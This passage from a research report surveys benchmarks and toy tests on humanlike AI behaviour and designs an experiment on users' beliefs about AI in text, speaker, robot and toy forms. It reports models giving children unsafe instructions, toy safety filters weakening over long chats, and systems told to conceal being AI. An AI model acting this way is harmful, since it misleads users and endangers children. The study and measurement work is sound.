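AnthroBench comes closest to joining the two kinds of test. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) built it to count humanlike behavior in text and describe it in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. One language model plays a user and opens each of 960 conversations with a prompt such as a question about the tested model's childhood. After five exchanges, three other models check the replies for 14 behaviors, such as claiming a body, claiming feelings or building a relationship with the user. For nine of these behaviors, at least half the cases first appeared after the opening reply, so a one-question test would have missed those cases.

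The researchers then checked whether the count predicts what people perceive. They had 1,101 adults chat for 10 to 20 minutes with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they had instructed to show either many or few of the behaviors. People who chatted with the first version rated it 4.0 out of 5 for humanlikeness, and those who chatted with the second rated it 3.25.

That is good evidence that the count measures something users notice. But a user can find a chatbot very humanlike and still know what it is, so the rating doesn't show whether anyone came to believe something false. The study also compared two extremes, and removing a few behaviors may not change users' impressions.

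Some benchmarks reward the behavior that AnthroBench counts. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) scores models on how humanlike their chat is over 100 conversations, and *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) uses 1,001 spoken samples to test how well models produce emotion, laughter and sighs. These are reasonable goals for an audiobook or a game, but for a toy bear, a high score shows only that the model could sound convincingly human, for example by sighing when a child puts it down.

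Speech safety benchmarks mostly examine how a model responds to the user's voice. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 22 tasks in English and Chinese. In one, an adult and a child each ask, in the same words, how to use a power drill. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio gave the child direct instructions every time. The best of the eight models took the child's voice into account about half the time, although leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked. When the researchers added the written words "The speaker is a child", the best text model responded suitably in 92.5% of cases.

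A toymaker can avoid this failure by stating in the model's instructions that its users are children. Avoiding it is harder with a family's smart speaker, because the right explanation depends on whether an adult or a child is asking, and that changes several times a day. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out truthfulness, which they regard as mainly a matter of capability, and they didn't test what listeners believe.

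Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, did ask listeners what they believed. In an online game, 397 people made 2,968 judgements about whether one speaker in a recorded conversation was a human or a machine. They took the nine AI systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. But the researchers had told some systems not to mention what they were, and they removed conversations in which a system still said it was an AI. The test therefore measures how well a voice passes for human when honest answers about being an AI are excluded. The listeners also only overheard the conversations, which may be easier to judge than ones they take part in.

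Most researchers who study robots use questionnaires, such as the Godspeed scales and the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), whose 18 items cover warmth, competence and discomfort. These scales record impressions and have no right answers, so a robot can score well on all of them even if its owner is wrong about where its recordings go. Having a language model fill them in for the user doesn't work either, since the models that Lockwood and colleagues tested misjudged how strange people had found a conversation.

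Testing finished toys has the advantage of examining the actual product. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, PIRG's 2025 tests, reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), covered inappropriate content, addictive design, privacy and parental controls. One of the four toys couldn't hold an internet connection long enough to be tested. The next year PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the safety filters of two of them became less reliable as conversations went on, which is another reason to run long tests.

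In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers tested three toys using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked set questions and played freely, and judged 27% of the replies they assessed to be unsuitable for children. In the organisation's survey, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts replies and the other counts parents, and testers deliberately look for problems. But a third of those parents also said they weren't sure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

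Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, complained to Education Week that companies hadn't tested these toys on children in a realistic way. His organisation's own assessment has much the same problem, because adults did the testing. The organisation states that children of five and under can't reliably tell AI from real people. That may be right, but adults can't establish it by talking to a toy through a child's account. The benchmark ChildSafe, from *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), has language models play children of different ages. This could help find bad replies before a toy goes on sale, but it can't show what a real child would believe.

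| Tool | What it scores | Gesture, gaze, lights or touch | Users' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnthroBench | Humanlike wording in text | No | Only how humanlike the AI seems |
| *SpeechParaling-Bench* | Emotion and other vocal features | No | No |
| *VoxSafeBench* | Responses to the user's voice and surroundings | No | No |
| *RealityTest* | Whether a model says it is an AI, in text and speech | No | No |
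| Godspeed and RoSAS | Impressions of a robot | Only as part of the overall impression | Impressions, with no right answers |
| Tests of finished toys | Content, privacy, design and parental controls | No separate score | No |

None of these tools gives gesture, gaze, lights or touch a score of its own. A laboratory could start with a fairly simple system test. It would log every movement, light and sensor on the device with the time, then search the log for mismatches:

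- the recording light is off while the microphone is on
- the eyes point at the wall while the camera is filming the room
- the head nods although the speech recogniser returned no words
- the toy giggles at a tickle that no sensor detected

The first two could be serious, while the last may be harmless play. Whether it is harmless depends on what people conclude from the giggle, which the log doesn't show.

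### One model in four forms

The simplest experiment on how form affects beliefs tests the same model in all four forms, each with and without a notice, which requires eight groups. Researchers assign people to groups at random. Each person meets only one version, because people who had already received the notice would remember it when they tried a version without it.

All eight groups should come from the same population, so that age can't explain a difference between forms. Children of about 8 to 10 can use all four forms, and adults could take part in a separate run. Four-year-olds can't read a text chat, so a study of them would have to compare only the three spoken forms.

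A session could run like this:

1. The participant gets the notice or, in the other groups, a message of the same length about how to start. The notice says who is answering, whether the camera is on, that the program doesn't run between conversations and so can't miss anyone, and that it sometimes gets facts wrong.
2. The participant answers 12 factual questions, gets the AI's answer to each, and answers again. The AI's answers come from a script, word for word the same in every form, and four of them are wrong.
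3. The AI asks five increasingly personal questions, starting with a favorite meal. The participant can skip any of them.
4. The participant and the AI talk freely for ten minutes, using the same version of the same model in every form.
5. In another room, an interviewer who doesn't know which version the participant met asks what they believe about it.

The second step is to measure over-reliance. To measure self-disclosure, coders read typed transcripts with every sign of the AI's form removed and rate how intimate and how sensitive each answer is.

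Researchers should ask at least some participants a few of the belief questions before the free conversation as well as after it. Otherwise, they won't know whether the script or the conversation produced a belief.

To measure whether people's beliefs about an AI are accurate, researchers have to ask questions whose answers they know. A general question such as "Does it have feelings?" is unsuitable because it has no agreed answer.

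| Belief | What the interviewer asks | How researchers know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it human? | "Was a person choosing what it said to you?" | They know which sessions had a hidden person |
| Does it feel? | "Will it miss you after you leave?" | The program doesn't run between conversations |
| Is it recording? | "Was it taking pictures of you?" | They turn the camera on in half the sessions |
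| Can it be wrong? | "How many of its 12 answers were right?" | They wrote the four wrong ones |

The camera is on in only half the sessions because, if every device filmed, a person who always assumes the worst would score 100% without having understood anything. With half of them filming, that person scores 50%, the same as someone who guesses. A laptop, a speaker, a robot and a toy bear can all have a camera, so the same question can be used for every form.

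### Keeping the comparison fair

Li and colleagues evened out the pauses between speakers and the volume of their voices, so that a slow connection wouldn't reveal that a speaker was a machine. The same fix would work for the smart speaker, robot and bear, which should also share one voice. That voice may sound odd coming from the bear, but if the bear had its own, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the plush body. Text should stay on the screen, because being able to reread it is part of using text chat.

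**Hidden people.** In many older robot studies, a person secretly controlled the robot, which makes "Is it human?" harder to answer than the researchers intended. The experiment can add some sessions, outside the eight groups, in which a hidden person gives the replies, to check whether people who answer "a machine" can tell the difference or give that answer every time. In the game that Li and colleagues ran, listeners recognised human speakers as human 87% of the time in English and only 70% in Chinese, so people do not reliably recognise a real person.

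In the scripted steps, the software can move on when the person stops speaking, even if it misheard them. In the free conversation, researchers should log each recognition error and keep the session, because dropping it would leave the spoken forms with the clearest speakers. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips that a speech recogniser misheard. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed 9.2% of clips in African-accented English and 6.8% in Indian-accented English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the Chinese accents. Excluding participants in the same way would remove the users the product serves worst.

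The system test that goes with the experiment should use questions people actually ask, as *RealityTest* did for adults. For toys, the conversations that Xiao and colleagues collected would be a good source, because children spent much of them testing who the toy was and what it knew.

### After the novelty has worn off

A person's first meeting with a talking robot is not typical of later ones. People may pay close attention to the notice on the first day and ignore it by the third week. They may also find out for themselves that the device gets things wrong. Researchers should therefore let participants take the device home for, say, eight weeks, and repeat the measurements in the fourth week and at the end.

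Asking about a belief can change it. Someone asked "Was it taking pictures of you?" may go home and look for a camera. To detect this, researchers can wait until the end of the study to question half of each group, then compare the two halves.

People also drop out, probably not at random. If those who find the robot creepy return it in the second week, the remaining owners will look content and trusting. The researchers should keep interviewing people who stop using the device, and analyse everyone as part of the group they were assigned to. They should record how long each person used the device but not adjust the main comparison for this, since the form may affect how long people use it.

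### Consent and debriefing

An experiment on honesty must not mislead participants more than necessary. A consent form that says "You will talk to an AI" answers one of the questions in advance. The form can instead say that a computer or a person may be replying and that the device may take pictures. Both statements are true of the experiment as a whole, but they will make participants more alert than a customer opening the product at home, so the study will probably overestimate how accurate people's beliefs are in ordinary use.

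The groups without a notice should still get a truthful answer if they ask. The researchers must also correct the four wrong answers before participants leave. After their diagnosis experiment, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues told every participant that the research team had written the AI's recommendations in advance and that these weren't medical advice.

Testing with children requires more care. A parent gives permission, but the child should also agree, after hearing in simple words what the study involves and who will see the conversation. The child should be able to stop without giving a reason. The questions in the third step should be mild, since the experiment doesn't require children to reveal anything very private. Someone qualified has to be ready to act if a child mentions abuse.

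Afterwards, an adult can show the child the speaker inside the bear, explain where the words came from and ask the belief questions again. If the child still thinks a person was talking, the adult should try another explanation. The child may be fond of the bear after eight weeks at home, so the researchers should decide before the study starts whether the family can keep it, perhaps with the AI removed.

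### How many people it takes

The experiment mainly tests whether a notice works better in one form than in another. Suppose the notice raises the share of people with a correct belief about the camera from 60% to 70% in text chat, while with a robot the share is 50% with or without the notice. The notice's effect is then 10 percentage points in text chat and zero with the robot, a difference of 10 points.

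The number of people needed in each of those four groups is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / D²

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares and D is the difference between the effects. The value of z₁ is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84, for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Putting in the numbers:

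n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 745

That is about 750 people per group, or 3,000 in all. Testing whether the notice works in text alone would take only about 350 per group, or 700 in all. The comparison between forms needs many more people because it subtracts one uncertain effect from another, and the uncertainties add up.

The eight groups would need 6,000 people in total. If researchers compare each of the other three forms with text, they have three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% false-positive risk among the three comparisons raises the requirement to about 1,000 people per group, or 8,000 in total.

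Robot laboratory studies are much smaller. Kim and colleagues had 32 participants, Hriscu and colleagues 34 and Darwesh and colleagues 60. A study with 60 people split into four groups of 15 would have about a 7% chance of detecting the 10-point difference, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. It would have an 80% chance only if the two effects differed by about 70 points. Even with 276 children, as in van Straten and colleagues' 2023 experiment, a study with four groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 33 points or more.

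Half of the 3,000 people would have to meet the robot in person. One robot running 12 sessions a day would need 125 working days for the first meetings alone. Twenty laboratories with the same model of robot and the same script could instead test 75 people each. Showing the robot on video would be much cheaper, but it would remove the robot's physical presence, which may be why a robot has any effect.

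Researchers need fewer people, about 190 per group, if they care only about differences of 20 points or more. Combining several questions about the same belief into one score would also usually give a more precise measure than a single yes-or-no question.

### Showing that form makes no difference

To show that form makes no difference, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. A small study with no significant result isn't enough.

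Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, such as 10 percentage points either way. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, a range of values compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can call the two forms equivalent for that purpose. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. With a 10-point margin, an interval from −6 to +2 points would show that the forms are equivalent, but an interval from −22 to +18 points would not settle whether they are, even though both intervals are centered on −2.

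The diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues shows both outcomes, although they didn't run an equivalence test. They estimated how much an expressive voice, compared with a flat one, changed the AI's effect on people's confidence, and the 95% interval ran from −0.33 to +0.24 points on a 7-point scale. With a margin of half a point, the voices would count as equivalent on this measure. For switching diagnoses, the 95% interval was too wide to fit within any sensible margin, because the AI's effect could have been anywhere from a third as strong to 39 times as strong with the expressive voice, measured as a ratio of odds.

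Showing that a notice works about equally well in two forms takes a large sample. Suppose the notice raises correct beliefs from 60% to 70% in both text and robot. To show with 80% power that the two effects are within 10 points of each other, a study needs about 770 people in each of its four groups. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 3,100 per group, or more than 12,000 people in all.

Setting the margin requires a judgement about harm as well as statistics. Among a million families with a talking toy, 10 percentage points is 100,000 families with a false belief. That might be tolerable if they overrate the toy's arithmetic, but much less tolerable if they don't know it is filming them.

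### A pass mark for a product

A company that wants to sell one toy needs to show that the people who use it mostly understand it, which doesn't require an experiment on thousands of people. Requiring only that people understand the toy as well as they understand a chat window would be the wrong standard, because a chat window can mislead people too.

No agreed pass mark exists. One reasonable proposal has two parts, and a product would have to pass both.

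In the system test, an independent laboratory asks the product 300 varied questions about what it is, what it senses, what information it keeps and what it gets wrong. Many of the questions come late in long conversations. To pass, the product must give no false answers. If it gives none, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate of false answers is below about 1%, provided the questions are a fair sample of what users ask. The device's log must also show no recording made while its light was off.

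In the **belief test**, the laboratory lets 200 people from the intended audience use the product and then interviews them. For a toy, all 200 should come from the youngest age group on the box. At least 80% of users must have a correct belief about whether a person is talking, whether the product will miss them and whether it can be wrong. The mark is 90% for beliefs about recording, since a mistake there can do more harm and a light or a shutter is a cheap way to prevent it. To allow for chance, 170 of the 200 must answer correctly to meet the 80% mark, and 188 to meet the 90% mark. The laboratory should repeat the test with people who have owned the product for a month.

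These thresholds are open to argument. An 80% threshold still lets a toy mislead one child in five, and a regulator might reasonably set a higher one. If no wording reaches 80% with four-year-olds, the toy fails for that age group, even if everything it says is true. The maker could then redesign it or sell it for older children.

A company could also coach users for the test, for instance by teaching children a song about the camera that they can repeat but don't understand. The laboratory should therefore change its questions regularly and ask for explanations as well as yes-or-no answers.

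Retailers could require such a test before a regulator does. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares Amazon's new screening of AI toys to the screening it might normally reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. A life jacket must keep a person afloat as well as carry an accurate label, and a belief test would hold a talking toy to a similar standard.
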